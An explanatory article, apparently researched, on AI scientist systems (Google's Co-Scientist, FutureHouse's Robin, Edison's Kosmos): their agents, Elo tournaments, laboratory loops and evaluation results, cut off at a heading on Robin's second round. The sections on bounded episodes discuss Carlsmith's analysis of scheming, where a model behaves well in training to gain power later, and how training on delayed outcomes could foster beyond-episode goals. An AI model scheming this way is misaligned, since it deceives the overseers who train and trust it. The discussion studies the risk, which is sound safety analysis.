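# Multi-agent AI scientist systems and their multi-hour autonomous runs

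## What an AI scientist system is and what counts as a bounded episode

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out several stages of scientific research, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, analysing data and suggesting experiments. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise papers and write code. A multi-agent system gives many copies of a language model different jobs on the same research question and passes results between them, sometimes for hours, before a scientist sees the output.

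Google built one such system, Co-Scientist, to generate and rank hypotheses. FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin to look for drugs that might treat a given disease. Edison Scientific, a company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse, built Kosmos to explore datasets.

### From a language model to a project

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. A long investigation soon produces more notes, code and papers than the window holds. As a result, research agents can take only a limited number of actions before they lose coherence, as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos*.

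An agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools and given a task. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next request. Finch, the data analysis agent inside Robin, has two tools (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). One edits and runs a cell of a Jupyter notebook, a document that keeps code and its results together, and the other submits a final answer. A rollout, which some papers call a trajectory, is a single attempt at a task from start to finish. A language model's output varies between attempts, so Robin can start ten Finch rollouts on the same data and look for conclusions they share.

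One of the published Kosmos runs shows how the larger units fit together. Researchers had activated a group of neurons that lowers body temperature in mice, and had found that the cooled mice suffered smaller brain injuries than the others. They then measured the small molecules in 17 mouse brains from cooled animals, animals kept warm and untreated controls. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos these measurements and asked which metabolic changes might explain the protection.

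One rollout was an agent's attempt to find the chemical pathways that differed most between the groups. Another was a literature agent's search for how cold affects the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten such tasks, adds summaries of the results to a shared record (its "structured world model") and uses that record to draw up the next tasks. A run includes all of these cycles, from when a scientist enters the question and data until Kosmos produces the finished reports. An average run contains 166 data analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts. Besides the run, the project includes the earlier work on the mice and the later comparison of Kosmos's results with the mouse researchers' own analysis.

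A project can also contain several runs. When Ghareeb and colleagues used Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, they tested five candidates from its first list in the laboratory, uploaded the measurements, and later tested ten more from a second list. People in the field use the term "lab in the loop" for feeding experimental results back into the system, which then revises its hypotheses.

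### The three systems compared

Ghareeb and colleagues cite a February 2025 preprint on Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed account, came out in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. The peer-reviewed paper on Robin appeared in *Nature* the same day, according to *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), a Nature Asia press release on both. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues had announced Robin a year earlier in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025).

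| | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | FutureHouse | Edison Scientific |
| First release | February 2025 | 20 May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Publication | *Nature*, 19 May 2026 | *Nature*, 19 May 2026 | Preprint |
| What a scientist supplies | A research goal in ordinary language; optionally constraints, papers, reviews and hypotheses | The name of a disease; later, experimental data and the kind of analysis wanted | A research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 GB |
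| What comes out | Ranked hypotheses and a research overview | A proposed laboratory test, ranked drug candidates and analyses of the returned data | Three or four reports, with each statement linked to code or a paper |
| Who does the laboratory work | Human scientists, after the run | Human scientists, between rounds of computation | Human scientists, before or after the run |
| Stated run length | 2 days, for one hypothesis | | Up to 12 hours |

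In the bottom row, twelve hours is the general upper limit for Kosmos, but the two days for Co-Scientist come from a single case, in which it produced a hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Gottweis and colleagues give no typical duration.

The published results also come from older models. Co-Scientist ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, and its team was already looking forward to using Gemini 3 when the *Nature* paper appeared. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them.

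The developers present all three as aids to scientists. According to Nature Asia, the Co-Scientist and Robin teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop. Mitchener and colleagues make a similar point about Kosmos, although a scientist cannot intervene between its cycles and must wait until the run ends.

### The claim about bounded episodes

AI scientist systems are relevant to the broader claim that AI can do valuable research in bounded episodes, without a persistent goal. A bounded episode is a stretch of work with an objective supplied from outside, a definite end, and no goal of the system's own that extends beyond that end. A persistent goal is one that the system itself keeps and acts on across runs, regardless of who is using it.

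The claim matters because a persistent goal might lead an advanced AI to scheme, meaning to behave well during training as a way of gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of this at roughly 25% for a somewhat better than human-level, goal-directed model trained by the standard methods on long real-world tasks. Scheming requires a goal whose payoff lies in the future. If research can be done without such goals, people could get much of the benefit of capable AI while removing one of the conditions for scheming. Carlsmith proposed an early form of this idea for AI safety research. He expected models to be able to do a lot of that research under human supervision over fairly short periods, for instance by running short experiments, drafting papers or finding bugs.

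All three systems have objectives, so the term "objective-free" is wrong if taken literally. Co-Scientist converts the scientist's goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria, and later judges hypotheses by those criteria. Kosmos's research directions are sensitive even to the wording of the objective, which Mitchener and colleagues list among its limitations. Robin needs only the name of a disease, but its developers built the rest of the objective into the workflow, which calls for ten possible disease mechanisms, a laboratory test for each, and then thirty candidate drugs for the highest-ranked test. An earlier version left the order of steps to the model, but the order was almost the same every time, so Ghareeb and colleagues replaced it with a fixed sequence.

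The systems produce smaller objectives during a run. In the mouse study, Kosmos began with a broad survey of metabolites, then narrowed to testing whether the cooled brains were recycling old nucleotides or making new ones. Such a task serves the run's objective and ends with it. So "objective-free" can only mean that a system has no objective of its own that outlasts the run.

### Episodes in reinforcement learning

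The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Definitions in that field tend to describe an episode as everything between an initial state and a terminal state. Carlsmith observes in *Two concepts of an "episode"* that this leaves open how to choose the two states. For a chess program the natural unit is one game, and for a chatbot it might be one conversation. Carlsmith calls such a unit an "intuitive episode".

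His own argument uses a different unit, which he calls the "incentivized episode". This is the period after an action during which its consequences can still influence training. If a developer trains a model from 1 January to 1 July, training cannot respond to consequences that occur more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be far shorter. A within-episode goal concerns only consequences inside this period, while a beyond-episode goal concerns what happens afterwards.

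Training on short episodes does not guarantee short-term goals. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for the gold coins it gathers in ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes or over all time, and if both goals lead to the same behaviour during the ten minutes, they earn the same reward. He compares this with evolution, which never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later but still produced some who care about the very distant future. A model in an AI scientist system could therefore bring a long-term goal from its original training, and a run with a clear beginning and end would not reveal it.

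Choosing a unit and calling it an episode does not settle what training rewards either. In another of his examples, the trainers count each day as one episode, and each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent under pressure to care only about today should take the 1. Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple programs in 2020. A basic policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens whichever actions earned more reward, learned to take the 1. But with some settings, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, produced agents that gave the 10 to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards from later days.

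Carlsmith posted this part of his report on the Alignment Forum, where a reader objected that the notion of an incentivized episode is confused and that some of his conclusions about beyond-episode goals therefore fail. Carlsmith grants that a precise definition is tricky and that nobody can assume they know the incentivized episode of a given training process. The rough definition is still good enough for the practical question of whether, in a research system, a laboratory result that arrives in June can change the model that suggested the experiment in January.

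An ordinary run does not train the underlying models, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trained beforehand. Co-Scientist improves its hypotheses during a run, but Gottweis and colleagues do this by adding written feedback to the agents' instructions. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, do not change. Carlsmith anticipated this kind of design, which he called "language model agents". It uses trained models as components, and nobody directly trains the whole system on whether it achieves what its users want. He thought that such systems could still show scheming-like behaviour, though they would not be schemers in his strict sense.

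### Four questions to put to a system

Carlsmith's distinction applies to training and needs some adapting before it is much use for analyzing a research run. The four questions below are a working test for that purpose and are not established in the literature.

1. Who sets the objective?
2. What ends the run?
3. What carries over to later runs?
4. Does anyone train or select the system on results that arrive after the run?

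The objective comes from outside the system whether a scientist types in a research question or developers build one into the workflow. The tasks that Kosmos writes for itself are consistent with the claim as long as they end when work on the question they serve ends. A system that finished one investigation and then chose the next for reasons of its own would count against the claim.

A person, a spending limit or the software itself can end a run. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos starts writing its reports once it "believes it has completed the research objective". Robin's cycle continues until a human has a satisfactory drug candidate. Both stopping points are tied to an objective set from outside the system. A process that launched its own successor whenever it finished would have no such stopping point, however short each run was.

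Carry-over means anything from one run that shapes a later one, such as stored memory, records or retrained weights. Memory that serves only a single run is not carry-over, even if it is called persistent. Co-Scientist's developers, for example, describe its "persistent context memory" as holding the state of the agents during the computation, partly so that the system can restart after a failure. Carry-over also need not involve a goal. A file of earlier results may give the next run a better start, but the next user still decides what to investigate. A stored instruction to keep working on the old question, whatever that user asked for, would carry over a goal.

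The question about training and selection applies the concept of the incentivized episode to research. Suppose developers retrained a hypothesis generator according to whether its suggestions had worked in the laboratory six months later. Each run might still take two days, but training would now respond to events half a year away. This is a real possibility, since Gottweis and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback as a future direction for Co-Scientist. The case is harder if a trainer rewards a hypothesis because an expert predicts that it will succeed. Carlsmith's definition excludes predictions because it covers only consequences that have already happened, but he warns that rewarding them is one way to get long-term optimisation out of short episodes.

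Developers can also create a similar pressure by choosing between finished versions of a system. Carlsmith describes a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the trainers keep only the agent that did best in the last game. An agent able to sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would then have an advantage, even if ordinary training rewarded only results within a single game. He expects this kind of selection to often create weaker pressure than direct training. If a research system turned out to have been under such pressure, from training or selection, that would not prove that it had a persistent goal, but it would remove one reason for expecting it to have none.

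None of the four answers can be inferred from how long a run lasts. Kosmos performs up to ten tasks in parallel. The same run would take much longer if it did them one at a time, and less time on faster computers, but the objective, the stopping point and the carry-over would be identical. A longer run mostly means more test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer rather than to learn. Even a two-minute program would have a persistent goal if it saved an aim of its own and restarted every morning to pursue it.

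Other measures of time are even less relevant. Much of the calendar time in the Robin project went to biology, because the retinal cells had to sit for seven days after filling their dishes before anyone could test a drug on them. Collaborators estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle Kosmos run would have taken them about six months of research.

Carlsmith points out that even a training episode lasting a month or a year puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after it ends. But he suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give the model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences.

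## How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist divides the work of a run between a Supervisor and six kinds of specialised agent. All run on Gemini but receive different instructions and information. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, illustrates the process with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

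### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

The scientist in this example asked for a new hypothesis about the cause of ALS, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. The hypothesis had to involve phosphorylation (the attachment of a phosphate group) of a protein in the nuclear pore, the channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Co-Scientist condensed this request into a short configuration that listed preferences (a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism), attributes to judge (novelty and feasibility) and constraints (the hypothesis should be correct and novel).

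This configuration is only a few lines long, but the software copies the goal and preferences into the instructions for generating, comparing and refining hypotheses, so a misreading at this stage would affect everything that follows. Co-Scientist's default criteria also require a hypothesis to fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Scientists can supply far more detail than in the ALS example, including hundreds of papers.

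The Supervisor uses the configuration to fill a queue of tasks. Worker processes take tasks from the queue and run asynchronously, so one worker can review an early hypothesis while another is still reading papers for a new one. The Supervisor periodically counts all hypotheses and those awaiting review, checks the progress of the tournament, and compares the methods that produced the hypotheses. It uses these statistics to adjust how often it calls each agent and to help decide when to stop. For example, if refined versions of old ideas were doing better than new ideas, it could assign more of the work to refinement.

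The Supervisor also writes its statistics to the context memory, and later rounds of computation read them back. An agent can therefore build on work that another agent did hours earlier.

### Generating and reviewing hypotheses

The Generation agent receives the goal, the preferences and, after the first round, feedback on earlier hypotheses. It returns a hypothesis with a rationale and a proposed experiment. It can search the web and build on the papers it finds, or chain intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. It can also look for areas that existing hypotheses don't cover.

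It also uses a simulated debate. Gemini is instructed to act as one of several experts in a discussion and to open with three hypotheses. In later turns it asks questions and criticises the proposals so far, and it ends with an improved version. The debate normally takes three to five turns and never more than ten.

For a goal much like the one above, the agent proposed that cell stress chemically alters two proteins of the nuclear pore. Under this hypothesis, the protein TDP-43, which forms clumps in the affected neurons of most ALS patients, then gets stuck at the pore and disrupts transport in and out of the nucleus. The agent suggested testing this in motor neurons grown from the cells of ALS patients and healthy people.

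The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses. Its initial review discards obviously flawed or familiar ideas without a search, to save compute. Those that pass get a full review with a literature search. In the ALS case, the agent found that earlier work had already linked TDP-43 to transport problems at the nucleus, but it judged the step through altered pore proteins to be new. It also criticised the hypothesis for not explaining why motor neurons would suffer more than other cells.

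The agent can also run several other reviews. In a "deep verification" review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and checks each one separately. A hypothesis can survive a false assumption if its central idea doesn't depend on it. In an observation review, the agent looks for puzzling published results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories, though it often finds none. In a simulation review, it works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for points of failure. This method assumes that large language models have learned enough about how the world works to predict the outcome, which is a strong assumption for an unsolved problem.

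This checking takes up most of the system's computation, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which describes the system as of May 2026. By then the agents could also consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins.

### The Elo tournament

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. It receives two hypotheses with their reviews, the goal and the preferences, and returns the name of the better one with its reasons. Its instructions are to disregard the scores in the reviews. These scores alone do not provide a reliable order, since a reviewer might give one hypothesis 7 out of 10 and another 8 for reasons that have little to do with their merits.

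Co-Scientist turns these verdicts into a ranking with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, their ratings R_A and R_B give the expected score for A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Because there are no draws, E is the probability that A wins. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

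If a hypothesis rated 1300 meets one rated 1200, the exponent is (1200 − 1300)/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. The favourite should win 64% of the time. After the match, the standard Elo system adds K × (S − E) to the favourite's rating, where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With an illustrative K of 32, the favourite gains about 11.5 points by winning and loses about 20.5 by losing. The other hypothesis's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

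The loss is larger than the gain because an upset is stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong. If the favourite actually wins 64% of such matches, its gains and losses cancel out in the long run.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would not change its predictions. A tournament of only bad hypotheses would still have a leader. Elo also assumes that each hypothesis has a single strength, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles could easily arise when one idea is more novel and another more feasible. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations and cite a study of this particular limitation, but they consider Elo a good proxy for relative rank.

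Comparing every hypothesis with every other would take too much computation, so the Ranking agent favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. The Proximity agent gives it a graph of how similar all the hypotheses are to each other. The graph also helps to remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection.

Co-Scientist compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns, in which Gemini plays a panel of experts. The debate is partly meant to reduce positional bias, the tendency of a language model to favour an option because of where it appears in the text. Lower-rated hypotheses get a single-turn comparison. This saves computation, but a good idea that loses its first few matches could get only brief comparisons from then on.

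### How the hypotheses improve during a run

The Evolution agent takes highly rated hypotheses and returns new ones. It can fill gaps in the reasoning with evidence from the literature, simplify an idea to make it easier to test, or combine the best parts of several ideas. It can also deliberately propose ideas that differ from the current leaders. The original hypothesis stays in the tournament, so a worse version cannot replace it. The new version enters with a rating of 1200, like any other new hypothesis.

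The Meta-review agent summarizes recurring problems in the reviews and tournament debates. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for an existing drug that might treat ALS. Such a drug has to cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain. Perhaps 90% of the reviews mention that a candidate has trouble crossing it, and the rest miss this. The Meta-review agent includes the problem in its summary, which the software appends to the other agents' instructions so that later reviewers check for it. The Generation agent can also avoid proposing drugs with the same fault, although it uses the feedback selectively so that it doesn't fit its ideas too closely to past criticism.

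Even with fixed weights, Gemini can produce better hypotheses later in a run because its instructions then include feedback on earlier ones.

When the run ends, the Meta-review agent combines the leading hypotheses into a research overview with suggested experiments. It can format the overview like a page from an application to the US National Institutes of Health, and it can name researchers who might be qualified to review the ideas.

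Scientists can intervene at most of these stages. They can revise the goal after seeing early hypotheses, write their own reviews, restrict the search to particular papers, or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, where the Evolution agent may combine them with others. They also choose which hypotheses to test. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour on the initial instructions and about three hours on the final review and selection.

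### Tests of longer computation

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether hypotheses improve during a run, using 203 research goals that people had entered by 3 February 2025. Most were in biomedicine, with some in fields such as mathematics and physics. They divided each run's generation time into ten equal parts and grouped the hypotheses by the part in which they appeared. For each part, they recorded the highest Elo rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged these figures over all 203 goals. Both rose from the beginning of the run to the end.

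Early and late hypotheses on the same goal compete in one tournament, so this increase means the judge preferred the later ones. But the time scale is a percentage of each run, so a scientist can't use the result to estimate how much improvement to expect from another hour or another thousand dollars of computation.

A second test compared Co-Scientist with people and with other models of early 2025. Seven biomedical experts set 15 difficult problems from their own fields and wrote down their best guesses at the answers. A tournament then ranked these guesses against hypotheses from Co-Scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini-high. Co-Scientist eventually overtook all of them, and its ratings were still rising at the end. When it started from the experts' guesses instead of its own ideas, its ratings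 improved at a similar pace at first and later rose higher.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the multi-agent design. Gottweis and colleagues report that o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less computation. A fairer test of the design would give each rival model the same computing budget, for instance by having it write hundreds of hypotheses and select the best. The rival models are also old by now, and the *Nature* paper mentions Gemini 3, GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 as models that could run inside Co-Scientist.

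### What the experts preferred

Both of those tests used Co-Scientist's own tournament to judge the answers. For 11 of the 15 problems, the experts who set them also ranked the answers from Co-Scientist, o1 and the two Gemini models, without knowing which system wrote each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. It also had the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

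An average rank of 2.36 is a very narrow win, since four answers placed in random order would each average 2.5. If the experts produced one ranking per problem without ties, Co-Scientist's ranks added up to 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. Ranking it one place lower on two problems would have made its result worse than chance. The experts also did not assess o3-mini-high or DeepSeek R1, the rivals that Gottweis and colleagues had singled out as competitive. They describe the evaluation as small and call for further studies, which seems right to me given these numbers.

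Four language models then ranked the same systems on all 15 problems, and all four put Co-Scientist first. Two of the four were from OpenAI, so any bias Gemini has toward its own writing cannot fully explain the result. Models from different companies may still share biases because they learn from similar text.

A larger set of ratings came from six oncologists and haematologists at one institution, who scored each of 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer on 15 criteria, such as scientific rigour and clear aims. Most of their answers were favourable, but another expert had already removed the proposals that were clinically implausible or unlikely to succeed, according to the preprint by Gottweis and colleagues. The ratings show that Co-Scientist can produce proposals that specialists respect once an expert has filtered them, but they don't show how it compares with other systems.

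### Removing one component at a time

An ablation is a test in which developers remove part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Several of the ablations in the *Nature* paper used GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some of the results are AUCs. Here, the AUC is the probability that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC would be 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect reviewer.

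| Component | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the Reflection agent | Novelty score for ideas already published, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Search in the Reflection agent | Correctness score for ideas known to be correct, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Search in the Reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution agent | Average quality score from a language model | 4.7 | 5.6 |
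| Meta-review agent | AUC on a dataset built by the developers | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

Search makes the biggest difference to novelty. Without it, the Reflection agent gave published ideas a fairly high novelty score, which is a serious fault in a system meant to find new ones. The Evolution agent's gain on GPQA is useful evidence because the questions have known answers, so the gain does not depend on a language model's rating.

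Search and Meta-review feedback barely changed the reviewer's AUC on GPQA. Even with search, the reviewer ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash in the search test, and a newer model might do much better, but this reviewer is a weak filter for a system that relies heavily on reviewing its own work.

Debates reportedly made the ranking of good hypotheses more accurate and reduced positional bias. Using several methods to generate hypotheses helped produce correct answers.

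### Whether a high rating means a good hypothesis

The tournament's main weakness is that Elo ratings are relative and a language model awards them. Gemini writes the hypotheses, reviews them, picks the winners and summarises why they won. If its judgements are biased towards elaborate mechanisms or confident prose, later hypotheses could acquire more of both and rise in the rankings without being closer to the truth. Gottweis and colleagues warn in the preprint that the rating may favour qualities unrelated to accuracy or to what scientists prefer. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) call the improvement "self-rated" in Google's announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*.

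The developers reply that the ratings agree with two outside standards. For the first, they entered questions from the hardest part of GPQA as if they were research goals, grouped Co-Scientist's answers into bands of 50 Elo points, and calculated how many were correct in each band. Some bands might contain easier questions, so they also had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times to estimate how hard each one was. Higher-rated answers tended to be correct more often. Choosing the highest-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%.

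This is good evidence that the tournament can detect correctness. But the winner was wrong on more than one question in five, even though experts already know the short answers to these questions. A hypothesis about the cause of ALS may depend on a fact that nobody has established, and debate between simulated experts cannot supply it. Agreement on GPQA makes the ratings more credible for open problems but doesn't show how accurate they are there.

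The other standard is expert preference, which Gottweis and colleagues say appears to agree with the Elo ratings. Their evidence is the 11 problems described above, where Co-Scientist came first by both measures but the experts' preference was barely stronger than chance. This is too little evidence to tell whether experts would consider a hypothesis rated 1500 better than one rated 1400.

The tournament is still a sensible way for a scientist with limited laboratory time to decide which ideas to read first, but laboratory experiments are a much better test of whether the leading ideas are true. Co-Scientist's developers and their collaborators ran such experiments on some of its ideas about leukaemia and liver disease. In bacterial genetics, they compared its top hypothesis with the results of earlier experiments at Imperial College London.

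### What Co-Scientist optimises

Gottweis and colleagues write that Elo "is not the direct optimization target" and that it rises as a result of the system's feedback loops. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where they call Elo a key metric that guides those loops, and with Gottweis and Natarajan's statement that the system's self-improvement relies on it.

The statements are compatible if "direct optimization" means training, or an explicit instruction to raise the score. No training takes place during a run, and none of the eight example prompts in the preprint mentions Elo. They are instructions for Gemini to propose a robust hypothesis, make an idea more practical or decide which of two hypotheses is better.

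Ratings determine which hypotheses the Evolution agent develops, which ones get more matches and which ones the scientist reads first. The Meta-review agent then passes on lessons from the wins and losses. Co-Scientist therefore selects for hypotheses that win comparisons under Gemini's interpretation of the scientist's criteria, whether or not the agents writing them are trying to win. It optimises the text of the hypotheses and the instructions for writing and reviewing them.

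This process lasts as long as the run. The judge assesses whether a hypothesis is likely to be valid, but selection depends entirely on the verdict given at the time. An experiment may not show whether the hypothesis is valid until months later, and a success then cannot raise its rating in a finished tournament. Agents also don't need to aim for that success to produce a better draft.

In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues suggest using the tournament rankings as feedback for reinforcement learning. Elo would then become something close to a direct training target, and the judge's preferences would persist in the weights after the run ended. This training would also reward hypotheses based on a model's prediction that they would turn out to be correct. Carlsmith thought this kind of reward could produce long-term optimisation from short episodes. The preprint separately lists, among the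 long-term risks of agentic systems, that they could develop intrinsic goals that influence the direction of research.

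## How Robin alternates between computer analysis and laboratory experiments

Robin's search for a drug against dry age-related macular degeneration shows how a lab in the loop works. The disease affects the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells swallow and digest the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. The swallowing, called phagocytosis, declines with age and is especially weak in people with macular degeneration, so a drug that strengthens it might help them.

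Robin worked on the computer and FutureHouse's researchers worked in the laboratory, in turns:

| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Proposed ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, then ranked them | Chose the disease |
| First drug list | Proposed and ranked 30 candidates | Supplied the preferences behind the ranking; picked the drugs to test |
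| First experiment | Outlined the test | Worked out the detailed protocol, changed a key material, set the doses, ran the test |
| First analysis | Processed the measurements and compared the drugs | Wrote the instructions for the analysis; repeated it as a check |
| Gene activity | Proposed the experiment and analysed the gene counts | Treated the cells, sequenced their RNA, prepared the data, repeated the analysis |
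| Second round | Proposed new candidates and analysed the results | Picked ten drugs, tested them, repeated the analysis |

### From the name of a disease to a list of drugs

Robin began by writing general questions about the disease. Crow, an agent that searches the literature and writes short summaries, answered them. Robin then used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, Crow wrote a report describing cells that could model it and an assay (a laboratory test with a measurable result) that could show whether a drug affected it.

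A language-model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the reports in pairs, with instructions to favour simple, quick and biologically relevant assays and to disregard persuasive writing. The winning assay measured phagocytosis in RPE cells.

Robin turned this choice into a short written goal for the next stage. It then drew on about 400 more papers to propose 30 existing compounds that might increase phagocytosis. Falcon, an agent for longer literature reviews, reported on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and Claude compared these reports in pairs as well.

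### How pairwise judgments become a ranking

Robin compares every pair when there are 25 or fewer options, so ten assays require 45 comparisons. Thirty drugs would require 435, so Robin randomly selects 300. Each drug appears in 20 comparisons on average, but Robin leaves at least 135 pairs uncompared.

To turn the verdicts into a ranking, Ghareeb and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives each drug a positive number called its strength. If drugs i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, then:

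P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The software estimates the strengths that best explain all the wins and losses, then ranks the drugs by strength. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in three out of four comparisons, and B to C in two out of three. The best fit makes A three times as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C. A is then six times as strong as C and should beat it 6/7 of the time, or about 86%, even though the judge never compared them. The formula is equivalent to the one in Co-Scientist's Elo tournament, but Robin fits all the results together, so their order doesn't matter.

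Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug candidates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview used their choices to write instructions for Claude, the judge. Claude must choose the drug most likely to succeed in experiments and eventually become a treatment. It must give the highest priority to existing evidence and also emphasise safety. Novelty can count in a drug's favour only if the science is plausible and the drug seems reasonably safe.

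On average, 7.25 of Claude's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected from random selection from a list of 30. Some agreement was to be expected because the experts' choices had shaped the instructions. When shown the same pair again, Claude chose the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This consistency makes its ranking more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

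### The first experiment

The researchers tested five of the top candidates: exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, the compound Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. However, Rodriques and colleagues wrote in their 2025 announcement that this round included ten drugs. The preprint lists doses for 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better than a round of five followed by a round of ten.

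Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescently labelled tips of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used pHrodo beads because they had them available. These beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, which makes them convenient for measuring phagocytosis. However, the beads were an *E. coli* product, and RPE cells in the eye mostly clear the tips of light-sensing cells. A drug that helps RPE cells swallow the beads may not help them as much in clearing those tips.

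The researchers grew ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human RPE cells, and treated them with a drug for one hour. They then added the beads and waited another three hours. Control cells received beads and the solvent DMSO, but no drug. Other controls contained cells without beads, or beads without cells. A flow cytometer, which passes cells through laser beams and measures their fluorescence, recorded at least 4,000 events in each well that contained cells.

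Finch had to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells before it could compare the brightness of the remaining cells. In one example of its instructions, the researchers named the software for reading the files and recommended a way to draw boundaries around the live cells. They also suggested Dunnett's test, which compares several treatments with one control while allowing for the greater chance of a false positive when making several comparisons, and told Finch to process every file before stopping. Finch wrote the code and chose the boundaries, but the researchers had already planned much of the analysis.

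Y-27632 is a research compound that blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. It nearly doubled phagocytosis compared with the control, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the *Nature* paper. A human analysis of the same data gave the same result.

### RNA sequencing and ABCA1

Robin next recommended RNA sequencing to find out what else Y-27632 changed in the cells. This method estimates how active each gene is by counting its RNA copies. The researchers ran another phagocytosis experiment, sequenced the RNA, and matched the sequences to the human genome. Finch then compared treated and untreated cells, using six samples in total.

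Robin combined eight Finch rollouts and reported how many had found a significant change in each gene. Some genes appeared in more than half of the rollouts. Combining rollouts protects against an odd choice in any one of them, but all eight used the same samples and the same underlying agent, so it would not remove a mistake they shared. A human analysis produced similar results, which is better evidence than agreement among the rollouts alone.

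The activity of a gene called *ABCA1* tripled, with an adjusted p-value of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸³. *ABCA1* encodes a protein that pumps cholesterol and other fats out of cells. It is a reasonable lead because *ABCA4*, a gene in the same family, was already a proposed target for treating macular degeneration. Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference between these samples, but the result doesn't show that *ABCA1* causes the increase in phagocytosis. The researchers could test that by blocking *ABCA1* and checking whether Y-27632 still works. Ghareeb and colleagues also acknowledge that any treatment that strongly increases phagocytosis might produce the same changes in gene activity.

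In this experiment, the researchers sequenced cells treated with Y-27632, although the preprint's abstract presents it as an explanation of how ripasudil works. Both drugs block ROCK, so ripasudil may well have the same effect on *ABCA1*, but the experiment did not test this.

### The second round and ripasudil

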